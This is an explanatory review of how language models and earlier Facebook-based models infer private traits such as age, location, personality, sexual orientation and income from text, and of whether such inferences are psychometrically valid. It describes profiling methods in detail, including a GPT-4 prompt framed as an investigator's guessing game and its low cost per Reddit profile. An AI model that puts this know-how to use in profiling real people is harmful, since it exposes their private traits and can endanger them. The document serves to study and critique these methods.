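# Inferring Private Traits from Text with Language Models, and Whether the Judgments Are Valid

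## How a judgment about a person from text is made and tested

Attribute inference means using clues in a text to guess a fact or trait that its writer did not state. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 2000s, mostly with programs built to guess one or two things, such as age and gender. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't have to be built for a particular trait. The same model can guess a stranger's age, income, politics, personality or state of mind from a few paragraphs and give reasons for each guess. Psychologists, who have been testing character and ability for a century, require much more than accuracy before anyone acts on a score.

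Suppose someone posts this invented comment on a forum:

> Off my third night shift and the kids want pancakes at seven. Mum thinks I should never have retrained. I just lie there going over every chart.

A model might describe the writer as a nurse in their late thirties, British or Australian, female, on a middling income, high in neuroticism and possibly depressed. Some of this has decent support. Charts and night shifts suggest hospital work. Retraining, with children old enough to demand pancakes, suggests someone past their mid-twenties, though it is hard to say how far past. "Mum" narrows the likely countries. There is little evidence for "female" beyond the fact that most nurses are women, and the only evidence for "neurotic" is one sentence about lying awake.

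One simple method is to ask a language model directly. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) put a person's comments between fixed instructions, sent them to a model and got back a list of attributes and values. Researchers call this zero-shot judgment because the model gets no scored examples to learn from. Another method uses texts from people who have also filled in a questionnaire. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) used the language model BERT to turn each person's written answers into a string of numbers, fitted an equation that predicts the questionnaire score from those numbers, and tested it on people they had left out of the fitting. Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself, using pairs of texts and scores.

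In all of these, the model is an instrument for measuring people. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this use from two related lines of research, in which a model imitates people or takes personality tests itself. The survey calls for different standards of evidence for each, so showing that a model can convincingly imitate a neurotic person does not show that it can recognize neuroticism in someone else.

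### Disclosed, recalled or inferred

When a commenter mentions having children, a model that reports this has inferred nothing. Software can find and remove such disclosures, but *Beyond PII* (2025) points out that it does much worse when a writer describes a landmark that only one city has, without naming the city.

Language models retain some of what they processed in training, so a model may correctly give a known person's age from memory, without using the text. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested for this with the names of 995 public figures. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave each person either a famous name or a made-up one, and asked three commercial models to label occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone. Some texts contained none of these facts (the person had joined a choir, say), so the only valid answer was "cannot determine".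 On these texts, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the famous name than for the made-up one, and the celebrity's age 14.9 points more often. Wang and Song call these unsupported labels "factually correct but methodologically invalid". Since 98.6 percent of them were true of the celebrity, comparing them with the facts would rarely have revealed the problem.

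When a text contradicted the celebrity's biography, none of the three models relied on memory, and hiding the name removed the effect. Few forum users are famous, so the problem is probably small for most writers. It could matter more when researchers test models on old public posts, which may have been in the training data. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments used in their study, and found that they had memorised only a few common links and quotations.

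The *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) sorts guesses about a writer into three tiers by how strongly the text supports them. "Certain" covers what the writer states or what follows by definition, as "near Mount Fuji" places someone in Japan. "Inferred" also allows evidence from institutional links and the habits of a trade, so a degree from Seoul National University points to South Korea, and talk of medication safety points to pharmacy. "Stereotype" adds names, tastes and customs. By these rules, the pancake comment supports hospital work as an inference, but "female" only as a stereotype. The tiers are hard to apply consistently, even within the benchmark. Its instructions treat a bachelor's degree plus seven years' experience as a sign that someone is in their thirties, though a person who graduated at 22 would be 29. *PDC-Bench* notes in a footnote that this instruction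 fits poorly with another of its rules.

Researchers also differ in how much guessing they allow. *GraphProfiler* (2026) prompts the model to avoid stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" where the texts do not support an inference. A model that must always answer will give more right answers and more wrong ones, so two accuracy figures are hard to compare unless both models were equally free to decline.

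Without such instructions, models claim much more than the evidence supports. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each invented user and asked them to write such things as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. A separate model, whose labels closely matched those of a human annotator, classed 35 to 49 percent of each model's claims about the user as stereotype or fabrication. Those tasks invite invention, so the rate should be lower when a prompt asks for evidence. Stereotyped guesses are often correct, but they are wrong about people who don't fit the pattern, such as male nurses, and an average accuracy figure hides those errors.

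### Facts, constructs and passing states

Someone could look up a person's age or city, but there is no such record of their neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad easily. Neuroticism is one of the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits (the others are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness), and psychologists can assess it only through measures such as questionnaires, interviews or friends' opinions. They call this kind of attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which made the idea standard, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". One of its examples is hunger. A researcher can record the hours since an animal's last meal, but hardly anyone means only that by "hunger".

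Many targets fall in between. Income is a number, but it can be a person's or a household's, before or after tax. Party can mean the party someone registered with, voted for in the last election or feels close to.

What counts as an error depends on the trait being inferred. If the model guesses that a commenter is 25 and the birth certificate gives 41, the model is wrong. If the model rates the commenter as calm and a questionnaire indicates anxiety, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone cannot settle which. Cronbach and Meehl noticed that people sometimes come to trust a new measure more than the one first used to validate it. People trusted early thermometers because the readings agreed with the feel of hot and cold, and trusted Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgments. Now people trust a thermometer even when the room feels warmer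 than the reading. A language model's judgments could in principle displace the personality questionnaire in the same way, but they would need something like the evidence that supported the thermometer, which went beyond agreement with touch. Different observers got the same readings, the readings made physical regularities clearer, and a theory eventually explained why the thermometer worked.

A single comment also cannot separate a trait, which lasts for years, from a state, which may pass within days. The commenter may be an anxious person or may be having a bad week on the ward. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, suggest that stories about particular events may reflect states more than traits. They asked 106 psychology students in New Zealand for two short autobiographical stories, counted words from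 a list of terms linked to values such as achievement or security, and compared the counts with a questionnaire about the same values. The correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 where two sets of scores have no linear relation, averaged 0.07. In a second study with 152 people, it averaged 0.12. Counting words is a crude method, so it remains unclear how much of the weak correlation comes from the method and how much from the stories.

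### How to read the accuracy figures

Researchers test a guess by comparing it with a criterion measure, such as a questionnaire score, a diagnosis, a label or a recorded event. The statistic they report depends on the form of the guess.

For scores that run from low to high, researchers mostly use the correlation, written r. It is positive if, for instance, the people whom a model rates as more extraverted also tend to score higher on an extraversion questionnaire. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the model and the questionnaire rank two randomly chosen people in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This is just under 60 percent for r = 0.3, 67 percent for r = 0.5 and about 80 percent for r = 0.8, compared with 50 percent by chance. An r of 0.3 across ten thousand people is plenty for a researcher who wants to know whether neurotic people write more about sleep,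 but for an employer choosing between two applicants it is only a little better than chance.

For yes-or-no traits, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the trait above a random person who does not. A model with an AUC of 0.8 for depression scores a random depressed writer above a random non-depressed one 80% of the time. The AUC does not account for the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. When a trait is rare, most of the people a model flags may not have it, even if the model's AUC is good.

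When a model sorts people into classes, researchers often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of people the model put in the class who belong there) and recall (the share of people belonging to the class whom the model identified). Suppose 10 of 100 writers are depressed and a model labels all 100 as healthy. It is right 90 percent of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for the healthy class and 0 for the depressed class. Its macro F1 is therefore 0.47, slightly below the roughly 0.5 that random guessing gets when two classes are the same size.

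Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same score when the thing measured has not changed. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos and then 74 a minute later is unreliable. Researchers can test a language model's reliability in at least two ways. They can run the same text again, perhaps with reworded instructions, or give the model something the same person wrote in another month. A model could easily score the same text consistently but give different scores to texts the person wrote months apart.

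### What is wrong with each criterion measure

The most common criterion measure for personality and well-being is self-report, a person's own answers to a questionnaire. It is cheap to collect, and on some matters the person is the best source. But people also flatter themselves, misjudge themselves and answer according to mood, and the noise in their answers limits how closely any guess can agree with them. Kjell and colleagues show how well a model can do under favourable conditions. Their 608 participants described in words how harmonious and how satisfying their lives were, then rated both on standard scales. The model's predicted harmony scores correlated at 0.85 with the actual scores. In earlier studies, when people took the harmony scale twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.71 to 0.77. But Kjell's participants answered nearly the same question twice in a row, first in words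 and then in numbers, so a passing mood would affect both answers. A model does not have this advantage when the text is about an unrelated subject, such as pancakes.

Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers have tested their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how well many popular measures capture the intended construct. If a questionnaire has not been tested this way, a model's close agreement with it does not establish how well the model captures the construct either.

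Ratings by friends, colleagues or classmates avoid self-flattery but introduce the halo effect, in which a rater who likes someone rates them highly on everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959) give an example from 1934 data in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had apparently rated something closer to general likeability.

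A diagnosis carries more authority, but it is also a judgment, which a clinician makes from a limited sample of behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They see no reason to treat that rating as the truth against which a test score should be judged. Diagnoses also leave out people who never saw a clinician.

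Annotators read the text and record what they think is true of the writer. Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles they studied themselves and scored how certain they were of each label. When annotators have little beyond the text, agreement with them shows that the model's judgments match a careful human reader's, but both may be wrong about the writer. The method also favours easy cases, because an attribute that no annotator could work out gets no label and is left out of the test.

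Recorded events, such as a party registration, a resignation or a death by suicide, do not depend on anyone's impression of the writer. But many of them are rare, records have gaps, and an event is seldom the same as the construct being measured. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes toward the church whose makers compared churchgoers with non-churchgoers. Similar scores in the two groups would have cast doubt on the scale. A near-perfect split would also have been suspicious, because some devout people stay at home and some indifferent people attend.

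### Validity belongs to a use

Because every criterion measure is open to challenge, one good correlation cannot settle what a score means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, since it might equally measure academic ambition. The case for anxiety rests on the whole pattern of correlations. In the example, the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

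Campbell and Fiske named the two halves of that pattern. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same trait, as when a model's extraversion score correlates with friends' ratings of extraversion. Discriminant validity is evidence that a score does not merely reflect some other trait, as when the extraversion score is only weakly related to the writer's vocabulary. To check both at once, they proposed a table of several traits, each measured by several methods. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measures of different traits, even when those use the same method, and much of the published research they examined failed this test.

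The well-being data from Kjell and colleagues show that a model can do well on convergence and less well on discrimination. Words about harmony predicted the harmony scale (0.79) better than the satisfaction scale (0.66), as expected, but words about satisfaction predicted both equally (0.75). When the model used all the answers, its two predicted scores correlated at 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the real scales, so the predicted scores were nearly identical and less distinct than the real ones. Something similar could happen whenever one model produces five personality scores from one text.

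Campbell and Fiske also described reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, running from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). On that view, when two language models give the same verdict on the same comment, their agreement is evidence of something close to reliability but says little about whether the verdict is true.

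A third kind of evidence is criterion-related validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters, as when applicants with higher conscientiousness scores get better performance reviews a year later. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is one overall judgment about what a score means and what actions it justifies. He disagreed with the many psychologists who had long treated the kinds of validity as interchangeable and thought any one was enough. He also held that validity is a property of the interpretation, never of the test itself, and extended this principle to inferences from any way of observing consistent behaviour, which includes a language model reading forum posts.

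Messick named two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The measure may be too narrow. The pancake comment, for example, expresses worry but shows nothing about temper or self-consciousness, which are also part of neuroticism. Or the scores may reflect something unrelated to the trait. If a model treats the short, plain sentences of someone writing in a second language as a lack of conscientiousness, it scores that person too low. Such errors become unfair when whole groups write differently, and in hiring they can produce adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group than for another. Unequal rates are a reason to look for the cause, but they don't prove a score invalid on their own, because groups may differ in a skill the job needs.

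Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned these ideas into a method in which the researcher writes out every step of reasoning from the response to the decision, then tests the steps. Bolder claims need more support. Evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify using the score to make a decision, and the interpretation may still be sound even if that use is bad. For example, a model's conscientiousness scores might track a questionnaire well enough to compare large groups of writers. Rejecting a job applicant based on the same scores needs further evidence, at least that they predict performance in that job and do so about equally well for different groups.

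This is also the profession's official view. The American Psychological Association (APA) publishes the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* jointly with two education bodies, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*), and therefore reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Some theorists think this definition conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it, and would use "validity" only for the first. The disagreement is largely about the word, since both sides want evidence on both points. US employment law has its own rules on what it means to validate a test.

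The current edition of the *Standards* dates from 2014, before today's language models, and is still the newest English edition in AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*. In June 2024 the three associations appointed a committee to revise it, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the revised foundations on 10 April and a companion session on workplace testing and other applications, at which AERA and NCME were still inviting members' comments. Respondents in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, asked for the new edition to cover AI and machine learning.

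For a judgment that a language model makes about a person, the standards come down to these questions:

- What text did the model read, did the writer produce it for that purpose, and was the answer already in it?
- Which criterion measure did the researchers use, and how far can anyone trust it?
- Does the score stay the same on a second run, and on the same person's writing from another month?
- Does it track the trait it is named after, or some neighbouring trait or general impression?
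- Is it as accurate for one group of writers as for another, including people who write in a second language?
- For what use is there evidence, and is that the use somebody has in mind?

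## Facebook Likes and status updates, 2013 to 2019

Before general-purpose chatbots, researchers who wanted to train a model to guess personality needed data from thousands of people who had taken a personality test. Facebook made such people easy to find. Between 2007 and 2012, about 4.5 million of its users installed myPersonality, an app that let them take psychological tests and share the results with friends. Many also let researchers record their profiles, status updates or Likes (the bands, products, pages and slogans they had endorsed with a click). Nearly all of the best-known studies of the period used data from these volunteers.

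### Predicting traits from Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 where the person had liked the thing and a 0 everywhere else. Nearly all of the table was zeros, and it had far too many columns for an ordinary equation. They compressed it with singular-value decomposition, which finds columns that tend to go together and replaces them with a smaller number of new ones. This reduced each person's Likes to 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀.

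Regression then looked for the weights that best turned those numbers into a known answer:

predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

For yes-or-no traits, the researchers used logistic regression, which gives a probability. Where few people had answered a question, they kept only 30 numbers per person. To test the equations, they split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine and predicted the tenth. They repeated this until every person had a prediction from an equation fitted without their answer.

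Predicted age correlated with actual age at 0.75. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for a short intelligence test, and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For yes-or-no traits, the AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing African American from white users, 0.88 for gay from straight men, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and only 0.60 for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21.

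The model mostly inferred traits from indirect clues rather than disclosures. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker clues, such as a Like for Britney Spears. Some clues had no obvious explanation. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

One weakness is that the study took its labels for party and sexual orientation from people's own Facebook profiles. Kosinski and colleagues warn that people who declare these traits may like different pages from people who don't, which could make the accuracy look too high. This matters especially in a study about privacy, because the test left out people who kept these traits off their profiles.

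The comparison with questionnaires also makes the model look better than it was. Kosinski and colleagues noted that the model's correlation for openness (0.43) was close to the correlation between two sittings of the openness questionnaire (0.50), and concluded that a person's Likes were roughly as informative as the test score. But the questionnaire had only 20 items for all five traits, and 0.50 is low for a personality test. Under the usual assumptions about random error, a perfect measure of openness would correlate with this questionnaire at about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50), well above the 0.43 for Likes.

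### Why 0.88 is not 88 percent

The abstract of the 2013 paper states that the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of men, one gay and one straight, and the model has to identify which is gay. The paper explains this, but many readers took the figure for the percentage of individual men classified correctly. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, for example, reports that Likes can predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases".

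In practice, nobody is given such pairs to choose from. In the sample, 4.3 percent of the labeled men were gay, so 10,000 similar men would include 430 gay and 9,570 straight men. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.88 puts their averages about 1.66 standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the model would classify about 80 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 343 gay men and 1,943 straight men, so only 15 percent of the men it flagged would be gay. Labeling every man straight, without using Likes, would be correct 95.7 percent of the time.

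With a stricter cut-off, the model wrongly flags fewer straight men but misses more gay men. If it wrongly flags only 1 percent of straight men, its list has about 109 gay men and 96 straight men, and it misses three quarters of the gay men.

An advertiser might be happy with the first list, since 15 percent is more than three times the base rate. If a government that punishes homosexuality had the same list, everyone on it would be in danger. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life even when wrong.

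### From Likes to words

The same method works with words in place of Likes. Psychologists had mostly counted words from fixed lists, such as swear words or words about family. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) instead drew their vocabulary from 15.4 million status updates by about 75,000 volunteers, each of whom had written at least 1,000 words. They kept every word or short phrase that at least 1 percent of the volunteers used. They also used an algorithm to sort words into 2,000 topics based on which words appeared in the same messages. They fitted their equations on three quarters of the volunteers and tested them on the rest.

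The model predicted gender correctly for 91.9 percent of people, compared with about 62 percent for always answering "female", and its age estimates correlated with real age at 0.84. Personality was much harder to predict, though the open vocabulary predicted every trait better than the word lists did. Extraverts used "party" more often, introverts "computer", and neurotic people "sick of".

This approach needs a very large sample. When Schwartz and colleagues repeated their search for words that distinguish men from women, they found 7 reliable differences with 500 people, 1,489 with 5,000, and 13,152 with 50,000. They also note that some researchers sort people into "high" and "low" on a trait and leave out everyone in the middle, which turns a modest correlation into a misleadingly high accuracy. Such a model can be used only on people already known not to be average on that trait.

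In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) built a similar model on 66,732 of the volunteers and tested it on 4,824 others. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the questionnaire scores. In *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018) pooled the results of many studies and got similar figures. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* lists those figures by trait.

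| Trait | Schwartz and colleagues, word lists | Same study, words, phrases and topics | Park and colleagues | Azucar and colleagues, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The largest studies drew on the same pool of young, self-selected Facebook users, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 is still a fair summary of what trained models could do, and it is the baseline for later chatbots that score such posts without training for the task. At a correlation of 0.38, the model and the questionnaire rank two randomly chosen people in the same order about 62 percent of the time.

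Azucar and colleagues also found that predictions were more accurate when models included people's demographics. This raises doubt about what the scores measure. If women report more neuroticism on average, a model can gain accuracy by giving women higher neuroticism scores, without detecting anything about an individual woman's personality.

### Computers against friends and spouses

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell studied 86,220 volunteers who had taken a 100-item personality questionnaire. They compared the judgments of a model that used the volunteers' Likes with those of Facebook friends who filled in a short questionnaire about them. The model's judgments correlated with self-ratings at 0.56 on average, and the friends' at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*,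 the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, so a spouse was typically still more accurate than the model.

The gap between the computer's 0.56 and the friends' 0.49 is small. The computer would rank two people in the same order as their self-ratings about 69 percent of the time, and a friend would do so about 66 percent of the time. The comparison also favoured the computer, because the researchers had fitted the model to self-ratings, while the friends gave their own opinions. A friend who rates someone as less agreeable than that person claims to be may well be right, but the comparison treats the disagreement as an error.

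In the data from Park and colleagues, the language model's scores also correlated with self-ratings slightly better than friends' ratings did (0.39 against 0.32, a difference that could be chance). But the friends had answered only two questions per trait, and in other research, ratings by people who know someone well usually correlate with self-ratings at 0.40 to 0.60. The average of the model's score and the friend's rating correlated at 0.45, better than either alone. This is the more useful result, because it shows that each contained information about the person that the other lacked.

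### The psychometric objections

By the end of the decade, psychologists were objecting that researchers had mostly tested only whether a model agreed with a questionnaire. Bleidorn and Hopwood, in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* (2019), argued that the models needed the same full construct validation as any new personality test. Tay, Woo and colleagues, in *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment* (2020), added that self-report may be a poor standard for judging a model, that nobody had shown how personality causes the differences in wording that a model uses, and that a model built on one platform and population may fail on another.

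Whether liking the "Curly Fries" page keeps predicting intelligence depends on why the two are correlated. If the page happened to spread among students at a few selective universities, liking it would predict intelligence only until other people discovered it. A vocabulary test is much less fragile, because it is no coincidence that intelligent people know more words.

Park and colleagues had already answered some of this. Their model's scores for a person's posts from two consecutive six-month periods correlated at 0.70 on average, which made them about as stable as many questionnaires. The correlation was 0.61 when the two periods were at least a year apart. The scores also correlated with friends' ratings, at 0.24. In 60 of 70 comparisons with outside measures such as political views and number of friends, the language scores and the questionnaire scores correlated with the measure in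 the same direction. In one of the exceptions, people with high conscientiousness on the questionnaire went to the doctor very slightly less often than others (−0.05), while people with high language scores went more often (0.12).

The model's main weakness was discriminant validity. Conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at only 0.17 on the questionnaire but at 0.44 in the model's scores, which was higher than either score's correlation with its own questionnaire scale (0.37 and 0.35). This breaks Campbell and Fiske's rule for telling traits apart. Park and colleagues trace the problem to shared vocabulary. People low on either trait write "damn" and "bullshit", and people high on either write "great" and "wonderful", so both scores partly measured pleasantness. They suggest removing the shared words, but expect that this would reduce accuracy.

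They acknowledge that they tested the model only on status updates by people who wrote a lot of them, and they say that anyone who applies it to another platform must validate it again.

Another approach was to stop treating the questionnaire as the standard. In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) extracted five new traits from the words of 49,139 volunteers, without using any personality scores. These traits often predicted income, intelligence and Likes better than the Big Five did. However, predicting an outcome well doesn't make something a personality trait. One of the five was associated with low income, but it seems to capture how teenagers write, and teenagers earn little whatever their personality.

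Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020) relied most heavily on the model's predictions in *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*. For 10,560 users, they measured the distance between self-rated personality and the personality a model predicted from Likes or posts. They treated a smaller distance as greater authenticity, which they called "Quantified Authenticity", and found that users who scored higher were slightly more satisfied with life. But when predictions correlate with self-ratings at only about 0.4, much of the distance must be the model's error. A quiet person whom the model classifies as an extravert may have been sincere. In their experiment, 90 students posted authentically for one week and in an idealized way for another. The students reported better moods after the authentic week, which supports a link between authentic posting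 and well-being but doesn't validate the distance as a measure of authenticity.

### Income and unpaid loans

Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, used Likes and posts to predict the incomes that 2,623 Americans had reported in a survey. The correlation was up to 0.43, and adding social and demographic facts raised it to 0.49. Income seems to be a firmer criterion measure than personality, but here it was still self-reported.

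In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) predicted a recorded event, loan repayment, from the text in which people on an online lending site explained why they wanted money. The data covered more than 120,000 requests, of which 19,446 became loans, according to the University of Delaware's *Words predict loan payments*. The wording helped predict default even after the model accounted for the financial and demographic facts that lenders normally use. According to *Predictors of Default*, borrowers who repaid tended to write "debt-free", "after-tax" and "minimum payment", while those who defaulted tended to write "God", "promise", "will pay" and "hospital".

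The improvement was modest, at one to two percentage points of AUC according to *NLP and Text Data in Credit*. Given 100 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model with text would rank one or two more pairs correctly. That could be worth a significant sum to a lender across thousands of loans, but it would rarely change the decision on a single application. Choice of words also seems to matter more than cruder measures of the text. Dorfleitner and colleagues (2016) found no meaningful link between default and spelling errors, text length or a few social and emotional keywords on two European lending sites.

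A default is a much clearer fact than a questionnaire score, but only people who got a loan can default, so the data cannot show how well the model would judge the roughly 100,000 requests that got no money. A correct prediction also does not reveal why the text was predictive. Netzer and colleagues write that borrowers leave traces of their intentions, circumstances and personality in the text. Someone who mentions a hospital may simply be ill, and a lender who scores applicants lower for using that word penalizes people for being sick, even if the word predicts default well.

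### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, drew this research into a scandal. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said in 2016 that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and tailor political advertisements to it. The company paid Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, who built a separate quiz app. It did not have the myPersonality data. About 270,000 people installed Kogan's app, and Facebook then allowed apps to collect data on users' friends as well. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had not consented.

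Published research gives a rough idea of how accurate such profiles could have been. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with each trait, and it only classifies people as above or below the median. It will be right about 62 percent of the time on each trait. If its errors on the five traits are independent, it will get all five right for about one person in ten, compared with one in 32 for coin tosses. Targeting people with such profiles could slightly shift the average response to an advertisement, but the profiles would be far from reliable descriptions of each voter's character.

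The company's own models may have been worse. Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported in 2020 that they had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Her investigators also found messages in which staff doubted the company's claims to clients.

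## Age, income and location guessed from Reddit comments

To build the Facebook models, researchers first had to match thousands of people's Likes or posts with the traits to be predicted. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that a general-purpose language model can infer such traits without this step. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a Reddit user's comments and asked for eight facts about the writer: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth. Its first guess matched the researchers' own answer about 85 percent of the time. Much of the later work reuses their question, scoring or examples.

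### What the model saw and how it answered

The study covered 520 randomly sampled public profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, about 11 per person. The model was prompted to act as an expert investigator in a "guessing game", reason step by step, and give its three best guesses for each attribute. For income, it chose among five bands, from no income to more than $150,000 a year. A guess of an exact age counted as correct if it was off by no more than five years.

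The study prints only invented examples modelled on real comments, to protect the users who wrote them. In one, the writer complains about an intersection on the way to work where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turning right pulls over to the left and waits for the lights to change, which keeps the car off the tram tracks. GPT-4 identified this as a manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne and named that city. The commute also suggests that the writer lives there rather than visiting.

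Other clues work similarly. Someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at age six was born around 1963, so the date of the comment gives their approximate age when they wrote it. A 23-year-old in Switzerland who had to do "RS" (recruit school) before university is probably a man, because military service there is compulsory only for men.

GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the labels (top-1 accuracy), and at least one of its three guesses was right for 95.2 percent (top-3 accuracy). Top-3 accuracy is a weak test for some traits, because three guesses cover both sexes and three of the four relationship statuses on offer. Smaller models did worse. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51 percent right, and the largest got 66 percent.

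Two people spent about a week labelling the profiles, working 112 hours in total. GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes for about $20, with eight requests running at a time. The human work would have cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, so the model was roughly 240 times as fast and 100 times as cheap. The comparison is slightly unfair to the people because they also graded how hard and how certain each label was. Still, GPT-4 cost only about four cents a profile, so cost would hardly stop anyone from profiling a whole forum.

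### Whose facts the score covers

Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles themselves, so the test leaves out any fact they could not work out from the comments. They could see which subreddit (a forum within Reddit) each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the model had only the text and dates. They kept only the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, so the 85.5 percent accuracy covers about a quarter of them.

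| Attribute | Profiles with a usable label (of 520) | GPT-4's correct first guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 273 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 38 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 151 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 200 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 94 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 53 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 78 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |

GPT-4 guessed age correctly for 94 of the 120 people with usable labels, or 78 percent. The other 400 people had no usable label, so its accuracy across all 520 could be anything from 18 to 95 percent. It is probably well below 78 percent, because careful readers found too little information to judge age in most of the unlabeled profiles. The study provides almost no evidence about how well GPT-4 guesses a typical user's income.

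The choice of forums also raised the score. The researchers drew comments from 381 subreddits where they expected people to reveal personal attributes, including many devoted to a city or country. Someone who writes only about chess openings would give away less per comment. But many regular users have written far more than 11 comments, and a longer history offers more clues. The study shows that when a careful reader can work out a fact from someone's comments, GPT-4 usually can too. It does not show how often a random writer's comments contain enough information to do this.

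Some labels hardly required inference. Of the 1,184 labels before filtering for certainty, 311 had the lowest difficulty grade, which covers comments such as a PhD student's mention of already having a master's degree. But GPT-4 did well on harder cases too. On the five attributes for which the study reports accuracy by difficulty, it was right 85 percent of the time at the lowest level and 69 to 84 percent at the four higher levels, although the highest had only 13 labels.

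When a second researcher labelled about a quarter of the data, the two researchers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both felt sure of. GPT-4 was right on 92.7 percent of those 222, so some of its apparent mistakes were on profiles that people also disagreed about.

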